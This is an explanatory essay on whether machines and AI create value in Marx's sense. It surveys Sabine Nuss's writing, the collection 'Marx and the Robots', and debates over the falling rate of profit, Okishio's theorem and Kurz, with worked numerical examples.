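# Sabine Nuss on value theory, machines and AI: can automation produce value?

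## Sabine Nuss, "Marx and the Robots" and the terms of the debate

Sabine Nuss is a German political scientist and publisher who writes about economic crises, digitalisation, automation and Karl Marx's analysis of capitalism. In 2019 she and Florian Butollo, a researcher on work and production at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, published the essay collection *Marx und die Roboter*, which appeared in English in 2022 as *Marx and the Robots*. Its contributors apply Marx's nineteenth-century theory to robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and digital platforms.

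Marx held that a commodity's value depends on the labour time people need to make it, and that profit comes from workers' unpaid labour. On this view, machines let a society make more goods but create no value themselves. A fully automated economy would then have enormous output but no source of profit. Marxists disagree about whether such an economy is coming and whether the theory still holds once machines can learn.

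When the English edition appeared, Nuss was managing director of Karl Dietz Verlag, the Berlin publisher of the German edition. According to Eurozine's author note, she had earlier been an editor of *PROKLA*, a German journal of critical social science, and head of political communication at the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation in Berlin. She wrote two relevant texts alone, the book *Copyright & Copyriot* (2006) and a 2012 essay on copyright. She co-wrote the introduction to *Marx and the Robots* with Butollo, but the collection has no chapter by her alone, so other people wrote most of the value theory in it.

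### Digital goods and private property

Nuss's early work *Copyright & Copyriot* deals with the conflicts over intellectual property that broke out once anyone with a computer could copy a song or a program without loss. In *Was hätte Marx gemacht?* ("What would Marx have done?"), a review for the Berlin weekly *Jungle World*, Schmidt (2007) finds that her argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that technical developments are neither progressive nor reactionary in themselves, since social relations determine what people do with them. The second is that all parties to the copyright dispute, including those who think of themselves as rebels, already take capitalism for granted.

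Her test case was free software, meaning programs whose code anyone may use, change and pass on. Some on the left saw in it the beginnings of a communist economy. Nuss answered that its champions meant the bourgeois freedom to do as one likes with one's own property. She also studied how companies used free software. VA Software, for example, made a product of the open-source way of working by selling firms tools for decentralised collaboration and helping them recruit developers. She concluded that a business often needs only small adjustments to turn a community of volunteers into a supplier for the market. She also argued that a programmer's social position matters, because a researcher at MIT can easily give code away, while a wage-earning developer at a private firm does not have that option.

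Schmidt has a reservation about the first assumption, since every technology reflects the purpose for which people developed it. Nobody designed the assembly line to make work pleasant, and the internet developed in academic science, under its rules, so business had to adapt it afterwards. This is a fair objection to calling technology neutral, but it offers little support to anyone who expects technology to end capitalism, because Nuss's company examples show that adaptation succeeding.

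Nuss's *Contested copyright*, published in German in December 2012 and in English a month later, set the same conflict inside a general account of capitalist production. It was prompted by ACTA, a proposed international treaty against copyright infringement that the European Parliament rejected after street protests. Nuss begins with German civil law, which lets the owner of a thing exclude everyone else from it. This power matters most for the means of production (land, buildings, machines and raw materials). Relatively few people control these, and they use them with hired labour to end up with more capital than they advanced. They then invest the return and start again, meeting people's needs only as a means of increasing their capital.

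The cycle works only if goods are commodities, available solely to those who can pay. Once a product also circulates for free, everyone who lives from selling it is in trouble, badly paid employees as much as owners. Nuss therefore treats "artificial" scarcity as a general condition of making profit, and finds it outside the digital world too, as when stewards search bags for drinks at a concert entrance or producers destroy food to keep prices up while people starve. Digital technology makes scarcity harder to maintain because a recording, unlike an apple, isn't used up when someone consumes it. Copying a digital product can also cost far less than developing it, since a program that took years to write may take seconds to copy.

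That last observation bears directly on a labour theory of value, since it is unclear whether the labour time that counts for a copy is the years spent making the original or the seconds spent copying it. Nuss focuses instead on the legal question of how firms keep charging for something that costs almost nothing to reproduce. Her answer is exclusion through licences, copy protection and surveillance of downloads. A trained AI model has the same gap between the cost of making and the cost of copying, so her account of property applies to AI more readily than most writing on the music business of 2012 does.

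Nuss expected neither the publishers nor the file-sharers to win. She argued that a single sector cannot leave the commodity economy, because the people in it still have to buy food. A flat charge on broadband connections would raise creators' incomes and then be passed on to consumers through higher prices. But she wanted to enlarge the self-organised projects in which producers and users cooperate without a market, without looking for a business model. *Copyright & Copyriot* had ended on a similar hope, that free software lets people imagine a non-capitalist way of producing. Schmidt thought this hope was forced, given what she had shown before it.

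None of this answers whether machines create value. In the 2012 essay, Nuss lists machines among the means of production and mentions labour separately, which is consistent with Marx. She says that capital grows "through the sale of goods and services", which describes how owners collect a profit but not what the profit consists of. Any position on value-creating robots attributed to her probably comes from a contributor to "Marx and the Robots".

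### The book and the two views it opposes

The German subtitle of *Marx und die Roboter* ends with the words *lebendige Arbeit*, "living labour", Marx's term for work that people are doing now, as against the past work that went into machines and materials. The English edition has "Human Labour" instead. Seventeen chapters follow the introduction. The sociologist Judy Wajcman opens by asking whether automation is really different this time, and four parts come after her:

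- "Productive Power Between Revolution and Continuity" goes back to Marx and to a century of predictions about factories without people. It includes Elena Louisa Lange's chapter on capital's appetite for surplus labour.
- "Robots in the Factory" compares the vision with what happens on shop floors and farms, with Kim Moody and Sabine Pfeiffer among the authors.
- "Digital Work and Networked Production" covers supply networks, software and the measurement of workers. Butollo's own chapter is here.
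- "Platform Capitalism under Scrutiny" runs from crowdworking to economic planning, by way of Sebastian Sevignani on the work of platform users and Timo Daum on AI.

According to the publisher's blurb for the German edition, the guiding questions are how an analysis in Marx's spirit can explain technological change, what is new and what is old in another form, and whether the critique of capitalism needs new concepts.

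Nuss and Butollo begin the introduction to *Marx and the Robots* with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot". In the play, a company sells artificial people as cheap labour, on the principle that the best worker is the cheapest. The first view Nuss and Butollo reject is that living labour is about to vanish. Their example is the journalist Kevin Drum, who wrote that intelligent robots will be cheaper, faster and more reliable than people and can work 168 hours a week, so no sane capitalist would go on hiring humans.

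Nuss and Butollo reply that such forecasts make technology into a fetish, an outside force that transforms society. They cite Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* as an example. Work in the United States has split into high-skilled and low-skilled jobs since the 1980s, and the book attributes this to technology, leaving out the rapid deregulation of the Reagan years. The editors find the same habit among critics of capitalism who warn of full automation and see an unconditional basic income as the only defence.

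The criticism is sound as a point about causes, but it weakens Drum's forecast less, because a machine that does a job better and more cheaply than a person threatens that job whether or not anyone fetishizes the machine. To answer the forecast, the editors need evidence about what firms do, and most of the evidence in the collection comes from its contributors. The editors add that robots are only part of the change. Companies also use data to adjust whole supply chains to changes in demand, and cloud platforms divide work in new ways among people ranging from scientists in different places to "precarious clickworkers" doing fragments of tasks.

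The second view is that technology will itself bring capitalism to an end. Its supporters usually cite the so-called Fragment on Machines, a few pages in the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks Marx filled in 1857 and 1858. According to Ike, in *The Limits of Post-Operaist Marxism*, the Fragment is the ultimate point of reference for Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, whose *Inventing the Future* imagines a society beyond work. The philosopher Antonio Negri had gone back to the same notebooks nearly forty years before them. Readers of this school take Marx to have foreseen full automation as the way out of capitalism. Nuss and Butollo stress that Marx was writing in haste during the first global economic crisis, trying to sum up years of study before a revolution he thought imminent. The title "Fragment on Machines" is not his either. This is a good reason not to treat the passage as his settled prediction,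 but it doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

Nuss had rejected a version of this second view years earlier, when she denied that free copying or free software would break up the commodity economy. In both cases she objects to inferring what a society organised around profit will do with a technology from what the technology makes possible.

### Reception

On the publisher's page for the English edition, Aaron Benanav, who wrote *Automation and the Future of Work*, credits the book with cutting through the hype, and the labour scholar Virginia Doellgast praises its range in a debate full of technological determinism. Publishers choose such comments, so readers can learn little from them about the book's weaknesses.

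Wimmer's (2019) review of the German edition for *Jungle World*, *Karl Marx und die Roboter*, is more useful. He found the book exciting and thought it mostly introduced Marx's concepts well. By his account, all the contributors argue that firms, seeking to cut production costs, automate where that is profitable and leave the dirty work to people where it is not, which results in worse jobs rather than less work. In support, Wimmer points out that people have to mine, build and maintain what the digital world runs on, from microchips, cables and server halls to the cobalt and copper in the more than seven billion smartphones that came onto the market in the decade after the first iPhone.

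Wimmer's complaint is political. He says the reader learns "nichts" (nothing) about how people could wage class struggles today, which forms of organisation would help or what resistance from below might look like. He would have liked the contributors to draw on Marx's political journalism as well as his economics. The verdict may be a little hard on the book, which includes a chapter by Nadine Müller on software and democracy at work and closes with one by Simon Schaupp and Georg Jochum on democratic economic planning. However, those chapters discuss how people might run an economy rather than how they would get the chance to do so, which was Wimmer's question.

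Wimmer also reports that in 2019 the contributors shared the expectation that digitalisation would be a hesitant process of search rather than a great upheaval. AI has since advanced much faster than that suggested. But the claim that firms automate only where it is profitable does not depend on the pace.

### Value and usefulness in a loaf of bread

The argument over robots depends on a few terms from Marx's *Capital* (1867), some of which mean something else in everyday speech. The example of a loaf of bread is enough to explain them.

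A loaf's **use value** is that it feeds someone, and this is the same whether a baker or a robot made it. A loaf on sale also exchanges for other things in some proportion, and Marx called the social property behind this its **value**. Value differs from price, which moves with supply and demand. Marx measured value by **socially necessary labour time**, the time needed to produce a good under the normal conditions of the day, with average skill and effort, so a baker who works at half the usual speed does not make bread with twice the value.

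Suppose a typical bakery bakes 1,000 loaves a day. The flour, the energy and the day's wear on the ovens represent 60 hours of work by farmers, millers, engineers and others. Money spent on such things is **constant capital**, so called because its value passes into the bread unchanged. Ten bakers work eight hours each, adding 80 hours of **living labour**. The day's bread therefore contains 60 + 80 = 140 hours of labour, or 8.4 minutes a loaf.

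The bakers receive less than the equivalent of 80 hours. Suppose their wages buy goods that took 40 hours to make. Marx calls those wages **variable capital** because the bakers add more value than they are paid. The other 40 hours are **surplus value**, which goes to the owner and is, for Marx, the source of profit.

Now an AI system takes over scheduling, mixing and oven control, and five bakers make the same 1,000 loaves. The system's cost for the day, counted in the labour of those who built and maintain it, is 10 hours. Each baker's hours and wages stay as they were. Once every bakery has such a system, the sums look like this:

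| Hours of labour in 1,000 loaves | Before | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Constant capital used up | 60 | 70 |
| Variable capital (wages) | 40 | 20 |
| Surplus value | 40 | 20 |
| Total value | 140 | 110 |
| Value of one loaf | 8.4 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

"AI is productive" is true in this example, because an hour of a baker's work now yields 25 loaves instead of 12.5. Marx called this capacity *Produktivkraft*, productive power, and never doubted that machines increase it. "AI creates value", in his sense, would mean that the system added more value to the bread than the 10 hours of labour it took to provide the system. By his definitions, it passes on only those 10 hours, the remaining bakers add 40, and each loaf is worth less than before.

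The two claims are easy to confuse because the first bakery to install the system does very well. As long as its competitors still need 8.4 minutes a loaf, that remains the social norm, and the bakery can sell its bread at the old value. It takes in the equivalent of 140 hours, spends 70 on constant capital and 20 on wages, and keeps 50 instead of the previous 40. Its accountants will say that the AI created value, and they are right in the business sense of extra income. Marx would say that the bakery has captured an advantage, which disappears when its competitors catch up.

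A company's higher earnings, or a machine's success at a difficult task, therefore cannot prove that AI creates value in Marx's sense. Someone who denies that AI creates value can still acknowledge what it can do, since a bakery with no bakers would still make bread. A critic can accept every figure in the table and still reject the theory, because the definitions imply only that the system adds no new value. The claim that hours of labour govern what bakeries charge and earn needs a separate argument.

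## Whether machines and AI can create value

In *Marx and the Robots*, Elena Louisa Lange, a scholar of Marx's value theory, argues that robots create no value. According to Wimmer, she separates the technical side of digitalisation, such as algorithms and computer surveillance, from its social side, to which value in Marx's sense belongs.

Elaine Graham-Leigh, who reviewed the English edition for the British socialist website Counterfire, gives an account of Lange's argument. It has five steps:

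1. A robot is a means of production, like any other machine.
2. Robots do not work for a wage, and they do not have to reproduce themselves.
3. A robot's cost therefore enters the cost of the product just as the cost of raw materials does, and the robot adds nothing beyond that.
4. Human workers do add new value, and their employers pay them for only part of it.
5. Surplus value therefore comes from human workers alone.

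Graham-Leigh thinks people who predict mass unemployment are so sure partly because they reject this conclusion. They assume that firms could dismiss everyone and still make profits.

The argument depends mostly on the point about wages. A wage has to cover what a worker needs to live and come back the next day, which in the bakery example took only half a working day to produce. On this view, a firm that buys a robot has paid for all of it, so none of its work is unpaid. Most objections to the argument start from the fact that a robot, too, can produce more in a day than it takes to keep it running.

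A machine that took 1,000 hours of labour to build and makes 10,000 items before it wears out passes on 0.1 hours to each item. If materials add 0.4 hours and the people running the machine add 0.5, each item is worth one hour. If the workers' wages for each item buy goods that took 0.25 hours to make, the owner keeps the other 0.25 hours as surplus value.

Now suppose the machine runs without people. Each item is worth 0.5 hours, all of it passed on from the machine and the materials, and there is no surplus value. If the machine needs a control system that took another 500 hours to build, each item is worth 0.55 hours, and there is still no surplus value. In both cases the owner has the same 10,000 items, and they are as useful as before.

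In a letter to Cosmonaut, an online Marxist magazine, Gil Schaeffer quotes Marx's rule that a means of production can lose no more value than it had at the start, which limits how much value the machine can pass on. If the machine lasts for 20,000 items, it passes on 0.05 hours to each, which is still 1,000 hours in total. Schaeffer complains that Marx applies different accounting rules to machines and to workers. In the example, the machine is counted at what it cost, while the workers are counted by the hours they work. If the workers were also counted at what they cost, an item would be worth 0.75 hours and nobody would produce a surplus. Lange therefore needs a reason for treating machines and workers differently.

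### An AI model as a machine

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, likewise classes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could take over nearly all human work, as constant capital. This includes the software, computing equipment and maintenance costs.

Suppose that training a model takes 2 million hours of labour, including the work of the engineers and the people who built the chips and the data centre. If the model answers 10 billion requests before a better one replaces it, training adds 0.72 seconds of labour to each answer. Each answer also wears out chips and uses electricity, which adds, say, another 3.6 seconds of labour. An answer then contains 4.32 seconds of past labour. If the model answered twice as many requests, training would add only 0.36 seconds to each answer, but the 3.6 seconds for chips and electricity would stay the same.

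An AI model doesn't wear out like a lathe, but it loses value when someone trains a better or cheaper one. In *Reclaiming Marx's Capital*, which defends Marx against the charge of inconsistency, the economist Andrew Kliman describes this as a general effect of rising productivity, which wipes out part of the value of capital firms have already invested. If 2 million hours went into a model and a rival can train an equally good one in 200,000, the older model can pass on only a tenth of what went into it.

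Copying a finished model takes almost no labour, which brings back the problem from Nuss's essay on copyright. If the labour of copying determines the model's value, the model is worth almost nothing, and most of what its owner charges is rent, an income from controlling access. If the labour of training determines it, the owner is recovering a cost. Marxists would have to settle this before they could say how much value a model passes on, though in either case it passes on no more than people put into it.

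Song puts the consequence in a formula. Let *L* be the total amount of work to do, *α* the share that AGI has taken over, *φ* the value a worker adds in an hour and *w* the hourly wage. Surplus value is then

*s* = (*φ* − *w*)(1 − *α*)*L*.

With 1,000 hours of work, *φ* = 1 and *w* = 0.5, workers produce 500 hours of surplus value before AGI arrives, 50 when it does nine tenths of the work and none when it does everything. Song states that the model assumes AGI creates no value, so the result is not evidence for that claim. In the formula, if new kinds of work increased *L* tenfold, surplus value would stay at 500 hours even with AGI doing nine tenths of everything.

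### Why labour and not corn or oil

In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, another defence of Marx, Wright (2021) concedes to critics that a surplus can be measured in units other than hours of labour. The unit could be oil, corn, energy or any other basic input, meaning a good that goes directly or indirectly into making everything else.

A hypothetical farming economy harvests 100 tonnes of corn a year. It needs 40 tonnes for seed, and the workers receive another 40 for 1,200 hours of work. The net harvest of 60 tonnes took 1,200 hours, or 20 hours a tonne, so the workers' 40 tonnes are worth 800 hours and they perform 400 hours of surplus labour. The accounts can also be kept in corn. The economy puts in 80 tonnes, as seed and food, and gets 100 back. Each tonne put in yields 1.25 tonnes, so on these accounts corn adds more than is used up. Both methods describe the same 20 spare tonnes,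 and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the accounts in labour.

Marxists often answer that value is a social relation between people. Wright calls this dogmatic because it restates the theory that the critic is questioning. He also rejects a reply based on Marx's letter to his friend Ludwig Kugelmann, in which Marx argued that every society has to divide its labour among different tasks. Wright objects that capitalist economies also have to allocate land and machinery.

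In *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, written for Cosmonaut in reply to Wright, Ross (2023) tries to show from market exchange that value comes from labour. People who exchange corn for iron treat the two as equal despite their different uses. Following the Marxist writer Nick Beams, Ross concludes that what they have in common must be the labour that went into both. But energy also went into both, so the argument does not single out labour.

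Ross's better argument is about how firms obtain robots and workers. Robots are products, so if a robot made goods worth more than it cost, investors would build more robots until the price of the goods fell to the cost of the robot. Firms do not manufacture workers, however, and people who own no means of production have to accept jobs in which part of the day goes unpaid.

That does distinguish labour from corn and robots. But in Marx's own theory, competition pushes profits towards the average rate, which is normally above zero. Kliman explains that a good's market price moves around its cost plus average profit. Ross's argument shows that robots cannot go on earning more than other investments, but the source of the average profit still needs explaining.

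*What Capital After Labor?* (2026) accepts that Marx's question of who captures the surplus still matters, but finds labour time incomplete as a unit of account because AI changes how much an hour of work produces. Marx had allowed for changes in productivity. Kliman quotes him as saying that an average hour yields the same value whatever its productivity, which is why the loaf in the bakery example became cheaper when output per baker doubled. The remaining difficulty is practical, because socially necessary labour time refers to normal conditions, and it is hard to say what is normal when some workers use AI, others do not, and the tools change every few months.

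### Robots that build robots

In the late 1890s, the Russian mathematical economist Vladimir Dmitriev attacked the idea that profit needs labour. Few people in the West knew his work before translations came out in French in 1968 and in English in 1974. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, he is now considered the first "Neo-Ricardian", a name for economists who explain profit by technology and wages without using labour values.

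Dmitriev imagined an economy in which machines make everything, including more machines. In a simple version, 100 robots build 110 new ones in a year and then wear out. If a robot's price is *p* and the rate of profit is *r*, then

110*p* = 100*p*(1 + *r*).

The price cancels out and *r* is 10%, although nobody has done any work. Dmitriev called this "a profit which will not differ essentially in any way" from the kind capitalists make now.

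In Kliman's example, four machines make five. He objects that Dmitriev can cancel the machines' price from the equation only if that price is above zero. Kliman expects robots to become free if they can multiply without limit and at no extra cost. The equation then becomes 0 = 0, and there is no rate of profit to calculate. Dmitriev himself had denied that natural processes such as animal breeding were an independent source of profit, and Kliman sees no difference between animals breeding and robots multiplying.

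He also objects that Dmitriev gives a robot the same price at the beginning and end of the year. If only living labour adds value, the 110 new robots are together worth the same as the 100 old ones, so each is worth about 9% less and the profit is zero.

Ross reaches a similar result with a robot that works ten hours a day, spends four of them maintaining and reproducing itself, and makes a widget in the other six. The robot costs nothing to produce, so competition drives the widget's price to zero.

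Free robots are plausible only if nothing they need is scarce. Real robots need metal, energy and land, and the owners of these can charge for them. Ross considers a monopolist, who could charge what the goods would cost to make without the robot. The extra profit comes at the expense of competitors who lack the robot. In Dmitriev's economy no competitors employ people, so this explanation does not apply there.

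Kliman's point about falling prices is limited in a different way, because he derives it from the premise that Dmitriev was attacking. It shows, as Kliman intended, that the example does not prove Marx contradicted himself, but it does not establish what a robot would sell for. Dmitriev assumed steady prices and Kliman's reading of Marx implies falling ones, but neither had an economy of this kind to observe.

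### A machine that can do a worker's job

Wright's article contains a thought experiment modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A taxi company hides its drivers in boxes, so that passengers can talk to them but not see them. It then replaces each driver with a robot that drives exactly as the driver did and costs as much to build and maintain as the driver earned. The company's income, costs and profit stay the same. If the driver produced a surplus, it is hard to see why the robot does not.

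Wright finds the usual answers inadequate. Workers can stop production by going on strike, but machines also stop it when they break down. People build the machines, but they have always used earlier machines to do so. Humans keep themselves alive, but so do animals, and a robot could order its own spare parts. This last point matters for Lange, whose argument relies on robots having no need to reproduce themselves.

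Wright's own answer is that Marx was explaining changes in profit, which the experiment leaves out. In Wright's view, profit rises when people work harder or find ways to get more out of less. Suppose demand for restaurant deliveries suddenly grows. Human drivers notice and start carrying meals between passengers, while the robots go on as before, so the company with human drivers pulls ahead. Wright's "causal powers" thesis is that people can turn to any task and improve it, whereas a machine can do only particular things. Cockshott and Renaud (2016), in *Humans, robots and values*, had drawn a similar contrast between the universal machines imagined by Čapek and Turing and a robot that their university department was developing to fold cloth.

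Wright's defence concedes most of what the critic wanted, because he accepts that robots can maintain an existing level of profit for a time. He also relies on what machines could not do in 2021, and they can now do much of it. AI models can read about a new market, suggest a way into it and write the software for it. Wright expected something like this, since he wrote that future machines might be "hybrid capital", able to produce surplus value until they became obsolete. Anyone who accepts his test has good reason to say that some AI systems already create value in Marx's sense.

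Ross thinks Wright has defended a theory that Marx did not hold. Marx said that nature is as much a source of useful things as labour is, and he did not trace value to human creativity. Ross gives the example of Albert Einstein, who developed special relativity in his spare time while working at a patent office. The theory later transformed industry, but in Marx's theory only Einstein's hours at the office contributed to profit. A slave, however able, produces no surplus value either. For Ross, surplus value comes from people who sell their labour-power (their capacity to work) to the owners of the means of production. If creativity were the test, Ross adds, Wright would have to say whether ChatGPT is a source of value.

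No advance in AI can refute this version, because a machine does not become a wage worker by learning to do more. But it makes surplus value depend on the worker's legal and economic position, even when the work is identical. If a hired labourer and a slave dig the same ditch, only the labourer produces surplus value.

Ross does not discuss the possibility that an AI system will one day legally own itself, pay for its own chips and electricity, and sell its working time to firms because it has no other income. Such a system would meet Ross's condition. Lange's premises would not exclude it either, since it would work for a wage and have to reproduce itself. Both arguments do exclude today's AI systems, because companies own them.

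### What the definition settles

Some people who say AI creates value use the word in another sense. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, defines value as a lasting contribution to the ability of people and communities to flourish, within social and planetary limits. By this definition, a machine that cured a disease would create value even if no one had worked on the cure. Ruan argues that once machines do most of the work, the labour in a product becomes a poor guide to its worth. Lange could agree, because worth in this sense is much closer to what Marx called use value.

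The Fragment on Machines can cause the same confusion. *Marx's technosphere and the AI powered transition to postcapitalism*, a January 2026 post on technosphere.blog, presents the Fragment as Marx's admission that value no longer depends on each worker's surplus labour but on society's stock of knowledge, which AI now collects and makes available. But in the passage quoted there, Marx writes that "the creation of real wealth" comes to depend less on labour time, and wealth for him consists of useful things. He adds that capital tends to turn the time that machines free up into more surplus labour. This supports the claim that labour time becomes a bad measure of wealth, which could be true even if machines create no value.

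If value means socially necessary human labour time, a robot adds none by definition, and no observation could show otherwise. Observation could disprove other parts of the theory. Marx held that total profit in an economy equals total surplus value, so profit should disappear if human work does. Whether competition brings the price of automated goods down to the cost of the robots is also a question of fact. Ross accepts that the final test of the theory is how well it describes reality.

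Such a test is difficult while people still work. An AI company with few employees and enormous profits is little evidence against Marx's theory, which allows firms with a lot of capital to take in surplus value that workers elsewhere have produced. In an economy with no workers, that explanation would fail. Rent could not explain the profits either, since it too has to come out of value created elsewhere. If the owners of robots, mines and power stations still traded with one another at a steady profit, Marx's account of where profit comes from would not fit that economy.

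A Marxist could reply that this economy was no longer capitalist, as Ross says of an economy whose robots can reproduce themselves. But Ross also predicts that full automation would reduce the rate of profit to zero. If any fully automated economy that still made profits did not count as capitalist, nothing could contradict that prediction.

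## Automation and the falling rate of profit

If only living labour adds new value, a firm that replaces workers with machines seems to remove the source of its own profit. Firms still automate because the first to do so earns extra profit until its competitors catch up, as the first bakery with an AI system did.

If a firm needs only 8 hours of labour for each item, counting machines and materials, and its rivals need 10, it can sell at the equivalent of 9. It undercuts them by an hour and takes in an hour more than its product contains. The customers it wins also bring it a larger share of the economy's total surplus value, so its rivals have to follow or lose sales. Graham-Leigh uses this to explain why a falling general rate of profit did not stop earlier waves of automation.

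### How the rate falls

The general rate of profit is surplus value divided by all the capital that firms advance, or *s*/(*c* + *v*). Automation raises the ratio of constant capital to wages (*c*/*v*), which Marxists call the organic composition of capital.

The table shows what happens as firms add machinery in a hypothetical economy with 200 hours of living labour. Everything the firms buy wears out within the year.

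| Hours of labour | *c* | *v* | *s* | Rate of profit | Ceiling, 200/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 100 | 100 | 33.3% | 100% |
| More machinery | 600 | 100 | 100 | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| More machinery, cheaper wage goods | 600 | 50 | 150 | 23.1% | 33.3% |
| More machinery, which itself gets cheaper | 300 | 100 | 100 | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Both become cheaper | 300 | 50 | 150 | 42.9% | 66.7% |

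The second row is Marx's basic case. In the third, automation has also halved the labour needed to make what workers buy, so the same real wage represents 50 hours of labour instead of 100. The rate of profit recovers somewhat. But workers who put in 200 hours cannot produce more than 200 hours of surplus value, even if they work for nothing, so the rate always lies below (*v* + *s*)/*c*, which is 10% when constant capital is 2,000 hours.

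The last two rows show changes that counteract the tendency. If the additional machines become cheaper to build, constant capital grows less than the number of machines. If wage goods also become cheaper, the rate of profit ends up higher than it began, even though capital in machines and materials has grown by 50%.

### Does the rate have to fall?

The last row of the table is a case of the problem that Michael Heinrich, a German Marx scholar, raises in *Crisis Theory, the Law of the Tendency of the Rate of Profit to Fall* (2013). Dividing the formula by *v* gives

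*r* = (*s*/*v*) / (*c*/*v* + 1).

Marx began by holding *s*/*v* constant while *c*/*v* grew, so the rate of profit had to fall. Heinrich objects that the machines raising *c*/*v* also make workers' food and clothing cheaper, which raises *s*/*v*. The numerator and denominator of the rate of profit, (*s*/*v*)/(*c*/*v* + 1), therefore both grow, and Marx gave no reason why the denominator must grow faster.

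Marx gives the example of 24 workers who each perform two hours of surplus labour, or 48 hours in total. Two workers, however productive, could match that only by working 24 hours a day without pay. Heinrich answers that this limits the amount of surplus value, but the rate of profit also depends on how much capital it takes to employ the two workers.

Adding some numbers shows how much the result depends on the value of machines and materials. If each of the 24 workers works eight hours, their wages come to 144 hours and the surplus to 48. With machines and materials worth another 16 hours, the rate of profit is 48/160, or 30%. If rising productivity then cuts the wages of the remaining two workers to two hours in all, the surplus is 14 hours. The rate stays above 30% until machines and materials are worth almost 45 hours, nearly three times as much as before. But if they had been worth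 156 hours throughout, the rate would have fallen from 16% to 9%. Heinrich's objection is therefore weaker for industries that already use a lot of machinery, unless that machinery gets cheaper.

In *Michael Heinrich, Marx's law and crisis theory* (2013), the economist Michael Roberts replied to Heinrich that Marx did explain why the rate of surplus value cannot grow faster than machinery forever. The ceiling in the table partly supports Roberts. Heinrich calls it absurd to assume, as he says Kliman does, that *v* is zero, but the ceiling holds at any wage. However, it falls only if constant capital grows faster than living labour, both measured in hours, and cheaper machines can prevent that.

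Heinrich also argues that data cannot settle the matter, because a past fall in the rate would not show that it will fall in future, and a past rise would not refute a mere tendency. Kliman and his co-authors reply in *The Unmaking of Marx's Capital* that Heinrich mistakes an explanation of why the rate falls for a prediction that it must fall. That is a reasonable defence of Marx, but it weakens any forecast that AI will drive profits down, because explaining past falls does not guarantee another.

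### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that the general rate of profit rises once a new technique has spread, provided that firms adopt only techniques that cut their costs at current prices and wages, and that the real wage (the goods a worker's pay can buy) does not change. This result goes further than Heinrich's doubts.

An economy that produces only corn illustrates the reasoning. It harvests 100 tonnes using 60 tonnes of seed and other inputs and 40 hours of work. Workers are paid half a tonne an hour, so wages are 20 tonnes, total costs are 80 and profit is 20, a rate of 25%. A new method produces the same harvest with 70 tonnes of inputs and 10 hours of work, so wages fall to 5 tonnes. Costs fall to 75 tonnes and profit rises to 25, so the rate of profit rises to 33.3% even though production uses three quarters less living labour.

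Calculating in labour hours gives the same result. The labour contained in a tonne of corn falls from one hour to a third of an hour. Surplus value falls from 20 hours to 8.3, but the capital advanced falls further, from 80 hours to 25. The rate of profit therefore rises from 25% to 33%, even though its ceiling falls from 67% to 43%.

Kliman replies, as he did to Dmitriev, that goods can lose value during the year. He counts the firms' corn at its value when they bought it, one hour a tonne, so they advanced 75 hours. The harvest is worth 80 hours, 70 from the inputs and 10 from living labour, which leaves a surplus of 5 hours and a profit rate of only 6.7%. If the technique stays the same, the rate calculated this way climbs back towards 33.3% over the following years, so it stays low only while productivity keeps improving.

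Lyu (2025), in *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit*, points out that most replies of this kind change Okishio's framework, so they don't refute the theorem under its own assumptions. Lyu keeps the framework and adds machines that last several years. For example, a machine might cost 1,000, last ten years and save 150 a year in wages. Depreciation is 100 a year, so the firm's annual costs fall by 50. But 50 a year is a return of only 5% on the original outlay. If the general rate of profit was 20%, it falls as such machines spread.

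In Lyu's three-industry example, the general rate of profit starts at 38.7%. One industry adopts a technique that uses 35% less labour and eight times as much fixed capital. The industry's running costs fall, and the general rate settles at 30%.

The result depends on firms buying a machine whenever it lowers running costs, without considering what the money could earn elsewhere. Lyu defends this assumption by citing Marx's definition of cost, Okishio's original equations and international accounting standards, all of which exclude the return on capital from cost. But accounting standards govern how firms report costs, and a company about to spend 1,000 would normally compare returns. Lyu accepts that earlier models that count the return as a cost still produce a rising rate of profit.

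Okishio's theorem also assumes that real wages stay constant. If workers win a large enough share of the gains from automation, the general rate of profit can fall even though every technique cut costs when firms adopted it. The theorem therefore shows that cost-cutting automation cannot by itself lower the general rate in Okishio's model, but it does not predict how profits will change in an economy where wages change.

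### Kurz and Nesbitt on an absolute limit

The rate of profit can fall while total profit rises. If the economy in the table grew to 400 hours of living labour, half of them unpaid, and 1,400 hours of constant capital, its rate of profit would be 12.5%, but total surplus value would have doubled to 200 hours. Robert Kurz, a German theorist of the value criticism school, made the much stronger claim that total value production is collapsing.

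Kurz explains why in LabourNet's *Marxsche Theorie, Krise und Überwindung des Kapitalismus*, an interview from the time of the Greek debt crisis. Rising productivity always reduces the labour in each product. In the past, lower prices turned luxuries into goods for mass consumption, and expanding production required more labour than the machines displaced. Kurz thought microelectronics had reversed this, so that capitalism now makes more labour superfluous than new markets can absorb. He took the growth of debt, financial bubbles and state credit as evidence, since capital would not need them if it could still expand on its own basis. He said that people who believe productivity raises value confuse the single firm with capital as a whole.

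Nesbitt (2017), in *Marx after Marxism*, takes up Kurz's argument. He contrasts the recurring struggle between workers and employers over wages and profits with a one-way process in which machines remove people from production. In his account, this process ends in a worldwide collapse of value production, although individual firms may go on making money. Nesbitt leaves the date open, whereas Kurz believed the turning point had passed.

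Song's AGI model makes the condition more exact. Human working hours fall when AI takes over the remaining human share of the work faster than new kinds of work expand the total. If AI's share of the work rises from 50% to 55%, total work has to grow by 11% to keep human hours constant. If it rises from 90% to 95%, total work has to double. The closer automation is to completion, the more new work is needed to offset the same increase in AI's share.

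In Song's model, the rate of profit falls as AI spreads, even when AI costs less than wages, and reaches zero when AI replaces all workers. But the model holds the value of older machinery constant while AI's share rises. Automating the production of machines would reduce that value too, so the rate of profit could fall much less before full replacement.

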